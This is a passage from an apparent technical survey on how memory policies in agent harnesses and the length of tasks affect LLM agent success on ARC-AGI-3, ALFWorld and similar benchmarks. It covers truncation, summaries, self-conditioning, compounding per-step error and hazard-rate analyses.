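The Standard scores vary by 45 points depending on effort, while the Adapter scores vary by about 3. One likely reason is that an agent without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game on each turn, and does this better with more time to reason. The Adapter scores are also so close to 100% that more effort can barely raise them, so effort might make more difference in a harder set of games.

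Oddly, Astra scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning (the bottom row) than with low effort. At the no-reasoning setting, it may have reasoned in its visible reply, which the harness kept, while at low effort some of that reasoning may have gone into private text, which the harness discarded. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so part of the difference could also be chance. The gap of more than 60 points between the harnesses in the bottom row is also odd. If the setting does switch off private reasoning, the Adapter had almost none to retain, and most of the gap must come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses.

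Runs with the Adapter cost between a third and three fifths less at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Adapter.

Astra scored 99.9% with the Adapter, while Sol had scored 7.8% on the Standard harness two months earlier. Many readers heard only the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the difference, though TNW had itself printed the comparison without that warning. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

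Newer models show the same gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the Adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%, as Faisal reports. The two models are about 20 points apart with the Standard harness and 2.5 points apart with the Adapter. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score, and which one to use depends on what a reader wants to compare.

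### Facts the agent can look up again

In a real game, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because it had lost a fact or because it played badly. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, therefore built artificial episodes in which only the availability of one fact changes. Early in an episode, the agent sees the fact or clues from which it can derive it. After some routine steps, the agent has to choose one of ten options, and only the fact tells it which is right, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time. In half of the episodes, the agent can use a step to look up the fact or its clues again.

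GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost reasoning model, played 200 episodes of each type with the full history and with a 24,000-token window. Neither harness gave the model its earlier private reasoning. The most important episodes are those where the agent saw the fact directly but the window had dropped it by the time the agent needed it. The table shows correct answers out of 200.

| Harness | Lookup possible | Lookup impossible |
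|---|---|---|
| Full history | 200 | 200 |
| Truncated window | 200 | 15 |

When a lookup was possible, truncation cost no successes at all. The agent noticed that it no longer had the fact and looked it up, 201 times in 200 episodes. When a lookup was impossible, it scored 7.5%, about the level of guessing. Writing $F$ for success with the full history and $W$ for success with the window, the difference between the two penalties is

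$$(F_{\text{no lookup}}-W_{\text{no lookup}})-(F_{\text{lookup}}-W_{\text{lookup}})=(100-7.5)-(100-100)=92.5$$

percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from 89.5 to 95.5.

The low score without a lookup mainly confirms that the window had removed the fact, since an agent can't report a fact it no longer has. The score of 200 out of 200 with one is more informative, because the agent could easily have guessed instead of checking. But the episodes made recovery easy: one action returned exactly the right fact, and the agent had steps to spare.

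Lencevicius registered the hypotheses and tests before the first paid run. The analysis code first labelled this result "inconclusive" because a fitting routine stopped too early. Lencevicius fixed the routine after seeing the results, but the counts are too far apart for the fix to have created the effect.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from another provider, showed the same pattern on the same episodes. With the window, it succeeded 200 times out of 200 when it could look the fact up and never when it couldn't. Haiku declined to pick an option when it lacked the fact, whereas Luna usually guessed, so Haiku's lack of successes there doesn't mean that its memory was worse.

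Other versions of the harness tested notes and summaries. Adding one sentence to the prompt, inviting Luna to repeat anything it wanted to carry forward, raised its score without lookups from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in only 21.5% of episodes, and it answered correctly in all of those. Guessing with 10% accuracy in the rest would bring the total to about 29%, so nearly all the failures come from facts Luna didn't write down.

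When Luna had both a summary and notes, it succeeded in 92% of episodes where it had to derive the fact and 43% of those where it had only seen it. The summary or notes still contained the fact in 92% and 38.5% of these episodes, respectively. Perhaps Luna treats a conclusion it had to work out as more important to keep than one of many values on a screen. Lencevicius considers this comparison exploratory.

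Truncation can also cost more, even though it sends less text. The window used 10% to 16% fewer tokens than the full history, but cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much with Luna. Providers charge less for input that begins the same way as an earlier request, because they can reuse stored calculations. When the harness drops the oldest turns, the beginning changes and less of the input qualifies for the discount. The discount, which cuts the price of a token to a tenth, applied to 94% of Luna's input tokens with the full history but only 48% with the window.

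### Splitting the gap between the two harnesses

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in at least three ways: what happens to old turns, whether the prompt invites the model to take notes, and whether the harness sends back private reasoning. Lencevicius changed them one at a time with Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high reasoning effort, on four public ARC-AGI-3 games:

- S0 is close to the Standard harness. It sends back visible text only, invites notes and drops the oldest turns.
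- S1 is the same, except that a summary by the model replaces old turns.
- S2 is S1 without the invitation to take notes.
- S4 is the Provider Adapter. It summarises old turns and also sends back private reasoning, but doesn't invite notes.

The table shows the score of the counted run for each game and configuration, on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 100.

| Configuration | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
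|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 18.11 | 5.44 | 6.45 | 6.94 | 9.24 |
| S1 | 100 | 100 | 11.21 | 41.11 | 63.08 |
| S2 | 18.06 | 100 | 14.29 | 12.95 | 36.32 |
| S4 | 100 | 100 | 14.29 | 73.02 | 71.83 |

The gap between S0 and S4 is 62.59 points. Lencevicius divides each step's change in the mean by this gap:

$$\frac{63.08-9.24}{62.59}=0.86,\qquad \frac{36.32-63.08}{62.59}=-0.43,\qquad \frac{71.83-36.32}{62.59}=0.57.$$

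Replacing truncation with summaries closes 86% of the gap. Removing the invitation to take notes reopens 43%, and adding the private reasoning closes the remaining 57%. The shares add up to 100% by definition, so the negative share, −43%, makes the other two larger. They also depend on the order of the changes. Nobody ran a version with both notes and private reasoning, which might have shown that either makes the other unnecessary.

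Each cell of the table counts only one run, and scores can vary a lot between runs of the same configuration. S0 played FT09 twice because model calls in the first run were unusually slow and the run hit a 12-hour time limit. The second run was just as slow and also hit the limit, yet the two scored 58.17 and 18.11. This 40-point difference is larger than the 27-point drop in the mean from S1 to S2.

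Private reasoning's share of the gap depends on a single replaced run. S2 played FT09 three times. The first run ended in an error with a score of 28.57, so under the registered rules the second run, which scored 71.43, should have counted. That run also ended early, because the model used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty summary four times in a row. Lencevicius then raised the allowance for summaries from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens and ran the game again, and this third run scored 18.06. Counting the second run instead would raise S2's mean to 49.67 and cut private reasoning's share from 57% to 35%. Lencevicius had registered two competing predictions. The first was that sending back reasoning would account for at least half of the gap. The second was that summaries would account for at least a third, reasoning for at most half, and notes for almost nothing. The first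 prediction holds if the third run counts. If the second run counts, neither holds, because reasoning accounts for only 35% of the gap and removing notes still accounts for about 21%.

FT09 also accounts for about three quarters of the apparent harm from removing notes. In SB26 the score didn't change, and in R11L it rose slightly. The new allowance further complicates this step, because S1 and S2 had different allowances in three of the four games.

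The evidence that summaries help is stronger. It doesn't depend on any S2 run, and the score rose with summaries in all four games. Using the first run of every configuration, regardless of why it ended, summaries still close about 70% of a 53-point gap. The time limit doesn't explain the gap, which was 54 points when Lencevicius scored only the first 150 actions of each run. But the published scores already showed the Adapter at least 20 points ahead in all four games, so the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to the other public games. In the benchmark's Kaggle competition, one entrant added layers to a harness one at a time and found that almost none of them helped by more than the variation between runs.

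### Early and late levels

ARC-AGI-3 games introduce their rules gradually, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. If memory is the problem, the weaker harness should fall further behind late in a game. Lencevicius checked this on ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games by counting how many levels the model cleared out of those it reached.

| Levels | Standard | Provider Adapter |
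|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 39 of 47 (83%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| 4 and later | 15 of 26 (58%) | 63 of 75 (84%) |

The raw difference grows from 11 points to 26. Adjusted for which games each harness had reached, it grows from 14 to 44.

The larger gap on late levels may not be a memory effect that builds up over time, because most runs clear the easy early levels and even a much better harness can't gain many points there. The odds, meaning levels cleared for each one not cleared, avoid this limit. From the raw counts, the Adapter's odds are 3.2 times the Standard harness's on early levels and 3.9 times on late ones, nearly the same advantage. Each run also stops at the first level it fails to clear, so the counts largely reflect how far each run got. A better test would start both harnesses at the same late level, with the same record of earlier play.

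### Forgetting in a simulated home

ALFWorld's household chores take far fewer steps than an ARC-AGI-3 game, but truncating the agent's history can still hurt performance a lot. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, on 30 chores with four memory policies, five times each. The policies that truncated the history kept only the system prompt and the four most recent messages, or about two turns.

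| Memory policy | Successes out of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| Four recent messages | 33 | 22.0% |
| Four recent messages and the agent's plan | 31 | 20.7% |
| Four recent messages and occasional reminders of the plan | 37 | 24.7% |

Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual chores, so they give no confidence intervals. The drop from 56.7% to 22.0% is still unlikely to be due to chance. Even if all five runs of a chore always ended the same way, leaving only 30 independent results per policy, the difference would be almost three standard errors. The scores of the three truncated policies are too close to rank them.

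Keeping the plan didn't help. A plan to find an apple, wash it and put it in the fridge doesn't record which cupboards the agent has searched or whether it has washed the apple yet, so the agent still has to remember these things.

The paper's main experiment looks at how much the plan matters inside the model. Mehta and Datta had the agent write a plan before its second action and continue playing. They then fed the model the same record of actions and observations without the exchange that contained the plan, and compared its internal activations just before each action. Their measure is

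$$1-\cos(\mathbf{h}_A,\mathbf{h}_B),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$ are the activations with and without the plan. It is zero when the two point in the same direction. Averaged over 80 chores and 15 layers of the model, it was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second.

The agent explains each action in words with the plan in view, and these explanations stay in both versions of the record, so the version without the plan soon contains pieces of it. The decline therefore doesn't show that a harness can safely drop the plan after one action. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time rather than shrinking. Mehta and Datta warn against using the measure to decide what to delete, and recommend keeping a broader account of the task, including unfinished sub-goals and important results.

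### When the memory policy decides success

The ALFWorld results seem to contradict the artificial episodes. An agent that forgets what was in a cupboard can open it again, so truncation should add steps without lowering the success rate. But the agent may run out of steps, or it may not realise what it has forgotten. A closed cupboard looks the same whether or not the agent has searched it, and nothing else in the room shows where it has been.

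In *RLiD* (2026), a paper on training language agents, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters played ALFWorld with only its last two steps in view. In most of the failed games that the researchers inspected, it cycled among three or four places with high confidence and left other cupboards unopened, returning to earlier states for 31 to 36 of its 50 steps. When the harness added a one-line list of places visited and not yet visited, success rose from 91.8% to 97.8% on games the model hadn't seen in training. With the list in place, extending the history from two steps to six raised success by less than a percentage point.

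The amount of text a harness keeps seems to matter less than which facts the text contains. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) uses a very small scoring program to select pieces of the history and keep them word for word within a limit of 2,048 tokens. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, agents with this selection completed 41.1% of tasks, compared with 44.0% for agents that kept everything.

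Truncating the history should do little harm in a game whose current screen shows everything the agent needs for its next move. Sokoban is close to this, and o4-mini gained nothing from a memory module when it played Sokoban in lmgame-Bench. If the agent has lost information but can go back and look, it needs extra steps, and it can still lose the game if its step budget is tight or it doesn't know that it needs to look. Truncation affects success most directly when it removes a fact that the agent can't see or work out again.

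Players of ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on facts of this kind because they have to discover every rule themselves. An agent can still do well there after dropping old turns. The Duck, a harness that won the first milestone prize in the Kaggle competition, drops its oldest turns when the context window fills up. According to Lencevicius, it also carries a structured note from turn to turn, which records the model's current account of the world, the goal, the effect of each action and the questions still open. The rule about red walls would stay in that note after the frames from turn 12 were dropped.

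## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent with a perfect memory can still fail a long task, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Researchers disagree about whether success falls with length because of the number of steps, the growing context, or the agent's own earlier mistakes.

### The simplest model

Suppose a task has $H$ dependent steps. The agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and it can't repair a mistake. It then succeeds only if it gets every step right, so

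$$P(\text{success}) = p\cdot p\cdots p = p^H.$$

To find the length at which success falls to a chosen level $s$, set $p^H=s$ and take logarithms. This gives $H\ln p=\ln s$, or

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps | Length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

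Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a single-step test, but makes the task length at which it succeeds half the time about ten times longer. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this relationship that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

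*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash made about 0.5 mistakes per 100 moves in tic-tac-toe, while the other small and mid-range models made 4 to 12. Under the formula, the chance of playing without a mistake falls to half after about 138 moves for Gemini and after 5 to 17 moves for the others. A player makes at most five moves in a game of tic-tac-toe, so even the weaker models would play many games without a mistake.

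### What the model leaves out

Many mistakes in games are reversible, such as walking into the wrong room. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors before they matter, only 0.1% of steps cause failure, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. But repairs take extra steps, so a tight step limit can cancel the benefit.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and an agent gets 99 of them right 99.9% of the time each and the other one right half the time. It succeeds in 45% of attempts. Adding 100 more easy steps lowers this only to 41%, but someone who assumed that all steps were equally hard would square the 45%, because the task is twice as long, and predict 21%.

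An error can also make later errors more likely, so *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats $p^H$ as an upper bound on success. But if any error fails the task, later errors can't lower the success rate further. The effect matters when the agent could still recover, or when the score gives credit for partial progress.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplied

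An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only the third kind of failure is possible. The prompt supplies the knowledge in a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The plan is a sequence of words, which the model receives one per turn. It looks up each word's number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−30), the correct replies are 12 and −18.

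The group tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At 99% per turn, it would have about the same chance of completing 69. Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task needs no knowledge beyond the prompt.

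Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The group scored each turn from the model's own previous total, so correctly adding 5 to a wrong total counted as correct. Carrying forward an old mistake therefore doesn't fully explain the decline.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for this decline. A longer context might make each turn harder, or the model might make more mistakes because it can see its earlier ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

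Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. The paper's explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a history full of errors makes another error likely.

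Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely text. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning, which may have helped by making them reason afresh each turn. If removing it did help, a harness that sends private reasoning back to the model, like the Provider Adapter on ARC-AGI-3, could cause self-conditioning again, because it would return the model's wrong conclusions along with its right ones. The experiment didn't test this.

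Reasoning also let models take many more steps within a single reply. Given a long list of words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, this is about one uncorrected error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Self-conditioning can explain why a model keeps making mistakes after its first one, but not why Qwen3-32B usually made its first mistake within 15 turns, because until then its history contained no mistakes. The effect could do more damage in a game, where an agent often has a chance to recover from a mistake.

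Other remedies had mixed results. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma models at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns worked better. The model didn't need the earlier turns because its latest reply already contained the running total.

### Repeated mistakes in games and household tasks

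Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read failed runs that another group had released with notes on the errors, and searched for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run broke down. They estimate that 48% of the ALFWorld failures resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in the simulated shop WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. They warn that whether a step in these tasks was correct is often a matter of judgement.

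The 48% is better read as the share of failures that involved repeated mistakes, because a model can repeat mistakes for reasons other than copying a long record of errors. The small model in *RLiD*, for example, kept returning to the same few cupboards mainly because its short history didn't show where it had been.

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) has another example from Connect Four, in which a tiny model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, played with several versions of the harness. The model exactly repeated an earlier failed move in 96% of its failures, whether or not the harness kept failed moves in the record, so seeing its own mistakes probably wasn't why this model repeated them. Banning the repeats reduced them to 12%, but illegal moves fell only from 32% to 28% of all moves, because the model mostly made other illegal moves instead.

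In long text adventures, *TextQuests* (2025) observed that agents increasingly repeated actions from their history as the context grew. Some got stuck walking in a loop, or treated an object as picked up when it wasn't. This fits self-conditioning, but also the simpler explanation that the models had trouble finding relevant facts in a long record.

### Step count or context length

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, attributes the decline to the number of steps. The study tests nine models, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3, all now old, on four tasks, none of which is a game. In three, the model receives a series of operations and has to update account balances, track a variable through a list of assignments, or apply edits to a short string. In the fourth, it follows a hidden chain by inspecting one node at a time.

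For the first three tasks, Mittal varied the number of operations from 2 to 32 and presented each problem in three ways. The slopes in the table are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

| Condition | What the model receives | Slope per doubling of length | Odds after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 64% of what they were |
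| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent history | −0.69 | 50% |
| Padded | All operations in one turn | −0.40 | 67% |

An agent that succeeded on 90% of two-step tasks would succeed on about 61% of 32-step tasks with the natural condition's slope and 36% with the compressed condition's. The natural condition also had the highest success rate at every length.

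Mittal argues that the decline is caused by the number of dependent steps rather than the length of the context. Shortening the context made the decline significantly steeper, when it should have helped if length were the cause. Putting all the operations in one turn made no detectable difference to the slope.

The experiment doesn't properly test this inference, because none of its conditions made the context longer while keeping the number of steps the same. The padded condition, despite its name, didn't add irrelevant text. The compressed condition shortened the context but also removed some of the model's earlier work, and that loss could explain the steeper decline. The context was also short by current standards, at thirty-two short operations. The results are a good reason to be careful about deleting an agent's history, but they don't show that a long context does no harm.

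Mittal also reports that the $p^H$ curve fits success rates better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the hidden-chain task, some models clearly depart from that curve. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of 8-step chains, which implies about 76% at 16 steps, but the actual rate was only 13%. Qwen2.5-7B fell to 7% at 4 steps and then rose to 33% at 16.

The paper's projections for other benchmarks don't follow from its stated formula either. With the reported average reliability of 0.61 per step, $p^H$ gives 2% success at 8 steps, but Mittal projects 42%. The projection probably averages the separate curves for each model and task. Some of those curves stay near 100% and raise the average, so the projection shouldn't be read as a typical agent's expected success rate.

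### How to tell the explanations apart

Shortening the model's history had opposite effects in Mittal's study and in Sinha and colleagues' study, probably because of what the shorter history left out. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the dropped turns contained nothing the model needed, but in Mittal's tasks they may have contained useful intermediate steps.

A better test would be to stop a run at a fixed step, change one feature of the record at a time, and measure the accuracy of the next step. The three explanations predict different effects on that accuracy.

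| Change to the record | If only step count matters | If context length matters | If self-conditioning matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace wrong replies with correct ones of equal length | No change | No change | Accuracy rises |
| Add irrelevant text | No change | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Remove correct replies that the model no longer needs | No change | Accuracy rises | No change, or a fall if errors remain |

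Sinha and colleagues made the first change, and accuracy rose in models that answered without reasoning. Serval (2026) made the second in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, where Qwen3-8B processed 400 short records without reasoning. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen so far, add two numbers, copy a code, and report whether the code had appeared before.

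Without extra text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When irrelevant text came before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while any effect on the addition was much smaller. Both conditions had the same number of steps, so the number of steps alone can't explain the errors. The extra text lengthened the prompt at step 100 only from about 5,900 to 6,700 tokens, which suggests that the interruptions did more harm than the prompt's total length.

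Serval also shows that an error can carry forward even when the model does each later step correctly. Around step 100, the researcher raised the count in the model's previous reply by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly but continued from the wrong number, so every later count was wrong. A reminder of the true count before each message corrected this within two steps.

Mittal found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. If the scoring compares each step with the true state, some of this drop may come from early mistakes, which make later steps wrong even when the model handles them correctly. Serval instead measures the hazard, the chance of an error at a given step among runs with no earlier error. Under the simplest model, the hazard stays constant while the share of error-free runs falls, so a falling success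 curve doesn't show that the agent is getting worse.

Harder questions late in a run can raise the hazard. They explain at least part of the rise in the hazard for recognising repeated codes, from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. After step 200, the model did not miss more of the codes that had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier. The extra errors came from codes that had appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could occur only late in a run, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats.

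### Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways

A long quest in a game tends to have more rooms, more objects and more ways to go wrong than a short one, so it is rarely equivalent to repeating a short quest several times. The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 combine rules from the earlier ones, so an agent has to use those rules together as well as make more moves.

The number of moves a puzzle takes can also grow much faster than its size. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, takes 31 moves with 5 discs and 1,023 with 10. A graph of success against the number of discs can therefore drop suddenly even if the agent's error rate per move stays the same. At 99.9% accuracy per move, success would be 97% with 5 discs, 36% with 10 and almost zero with 13.

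*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how ordinary benchmarks mix task length with difficulty. In τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, telecom tasks take an average of 59.6 steps and retail tasks 26.6. Three models scored 34% to 49% on telecom and 74% to 79% on retail. If every step had the same chance of failure in both, the retail scores would imply 51% to 59% on telecom. Under this simple model, the extra length explains only part of the gap.

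Yang and colleagues built a benchmark that lets them control length and difficulty separately. The agent receives a partly filled grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and has to fill the hidden slots. Each slot has 25 candidates, and only one is correct. Some wrong candidates break a rule for that slot, such as a price limit, and the agent can rule them out one by one. Others, called decoys, fit the slot but make it impossible to satisfy a rule for the whole grid, such as a limit on total cost. The number of hidden slots sets the length, and the number of decoys sets the difficulty.

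With no decoys, the number of steps the agents took grew roughly in line with the number of slots. Scores fell as decoys were added to tasks with 15 slots. The main results cover 13 models, with 1 to 21 slots and 0 to 25 decoys. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, scored 84.9% overall, and stronger models generally scored lower as slots or decoys increased.

Length and difficulty aren't perfectly separated, because all the slots share the rules for the whole grid. A wrong choice in one slot can rule out the right choice in another, so adding slots can also make each decision harder. The separation is best with no decoys, when the agent can settle each slot by its own rules. Each combination of length and difficulty contains only six tasks, one from each subject area, so small differences between neighbouring combinations mean little.

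### When the world still contains the mistake

In Sinha and colleagues' test, correcting the history removed the mistake entirely, because the running total existed only in the text. In a game, a wrong move also changes the board. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used AgentCE-Bench to test the effect of correcting the history but not the world.

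Researchers froze 319 runs after an agent had put a wrong item in the grid, had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there, and measured how many of the next two or three unfinished slots ended up correct. The models got 66% of these slots right with a note that truthfully described the error and named the right item, compared with 51% with a note of the same length that contained no information. When the researchers instead rewrote the record so that the agent seemed to have chosen the right item all along, the models got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited record.

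The false record probably hurt because it made the slot look finished. The wrong item was in one of the scored slots in 272 of the 319 runs, so a model that relied on the record would leave it there. Most runs also used all 24 remaining steps, so the step limit may explain part of the difference.

A test of self-conditioning in a game must therefore avoid making the record false. One way is to edit only mistakes that did not change the game world, such as commands that ALFWorld rejected. Researchers could replace several of these with harmless valid commands of the same length, such as looking around, and let the agent continue. If it then made fewer mistakes, self-conditioning would be a good explanation.

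### Length studies in games and simulated homes

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled study of task length in a game. It reduces Sokoban to a corridor one cell wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them, so the solution is to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors ranged from 5 to 100 cells, and DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B each attempted every length 32 times.

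Accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that a small chance of miscounting at each cell compounds, as in the $p^H$ formula. But GPT-5-mini's accuracy had an unexplained peak near 50 cells, which that formula can't produce.

The study's evidence suggests that the decline comes from trouble counting, although the abstract interprets it as a fundamental limit on planning ahead. Giving GPT-5-mini a planning program that could solve the puzzle from a correct description helped only modestly. The program usually found a valid solution to the model's description, but that description often gave the wrong corridor length. The models also had to write the whole solution in one reply, so longer tasks required longer written plans. An agent that saw the corridor after every push could keep pushing until the box reached the goal.

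Evidence from simulated homes is less controlled. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models achieved 59% of the individual goals in LongAct, a benchmark of long household jobs, but completed only 16% of the full tasks. If an agent had a 59% chance of achieving each goal, independent of the others, it would complete about 21% of tasks with three goals and 12% of tasks with four, which is a similar gap. The goals in a real chore aren't independent, so this is only a rough check.

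Some studies track errors within a single long game. In a chess variant with hidden information, *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that attempts at illegal moves rose from 1.2% in a model's first 25 moves to 4.5% in the next 25 and 20.0% after that, though few games lasted that long. The share of replies in the correct format fell from 85.6% in the first 25 moves to 47.8% in the next 25. It also fell in ordinary chess, from 85.8% to 65.7%, so the hidden information explains only part of the decline. These rates don't isolate the effect of length, because middlegame positions also differ from openings, which models have learned well from published games.

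Failures caused by a step limit can also be mistaken for an effect of task length. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) found that some ARC-AGI-3 games had appeared hard only because they needed 52 to 200 steps and the agent's limit was 50 to 80.

### Measuring length in human time

Steps are a poor unit for comparing very different tasks, since one step may be a key press or a whole subtask. METR, which evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's tasks are mostly software work, not games.

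Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simplest model to these data, measuring task length by the minutes a human would need instead of by steps. If the chance of failing in each minute is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should then be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

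In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve and found that, for every model, success on long tasks fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. Ord concluded that an agent's chance of failing at any given moment falls as a task goes on.

The data don't support that conclusion. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard within every task is constant. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of surviving each minute in half of the tasks and a 98% chance in the other half. It completes 52% of 100-minute tasks and 42% of 200-minute tasks. If all the tasks had the same constant hazard, it would complete only 27% of the longer ones. The overall hazard seems to decline only because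 nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. If an agent solves some tasks every time and others never, its failures depend mostly on which task it gets, while chance mistakes matter more if results vary between runs of the same task. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For five frontier models in the older of two datasets, the results suggested a rising hazard, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

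Even a rising hazard could mean either that mistakes build up during a task or that tasks which take people longer are disproportionately hard for AI agents. To tell these apart, Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and deliberately inserted errors. Games are well suited to this, because a researcher can save a position partway through and start the agent from there.

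## Planning the whole task at once or step by step

Plan length, the number of actions the model commits to in one reply, partly determines how soon an agent can react to a mistake. The model can write out every action before the agent moves, or it can choose one action at a time and see each result before choosing the next. Many harnesses instead accept a few actions per reply.

If a task needs $H$ actions and each reply contains $k$ of them, the model needs about $H/k$ calls when nothing goes wrong. Longer plans need fewer calls, and they can keep the agent working towards one goal when it might wander if it decided again every turn. But the agent can't react to new events between replies. If a surprise is equally likely at each position in a batch of $k$ actions, the agent carries out another $(k-1)/2$ actions on average before the model can respond. This average is zero for single actions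 and 4.5 for batches of ten.

### A locked door

Suppose an agent in a hall is carrying a letter that it has to leave on the desk in the study. It can see that the study door is closed, but not that it is locked. Earlier, it passed a key in the kitchen. Its plan has five actions: go to the door, open it, enter the study, go to the desk, and put down the letter. After discovering the lock, the agent needs eight more: go to the kitchen, take the key, return to the door, unlock it, and then carry out the last four actions of the original plan.

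| Harness | Model calls | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, continues after a failure | 1 | 5 | Letter on the hall floor |
| Whole plan, asks for a new one after a failure | 2 | 10 | Delivered |
| Four actions per reply, continues after a failure | 3 | 12 | Delivered |
| One action per reply | 10 | 10 | Delivered |

In the first row, the agent fails to open the door, enter the study or reach the desk. But the last action still works, so the agent drops the letter in the hall. Continuing a plan after a step fails can do harm as well as waste steps.

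A harness can prevent this by discarding the remaining actions when one fails and prompting the model for a new plan. It can also prompt the model to repair the old plan, which here would mean inserting five actions before the last three. Both methods work only if the harness can detect that something has gone wrong. If the study had two desks and the agent went to the wrong one, every action would succeed and the harness would continue with the plan.

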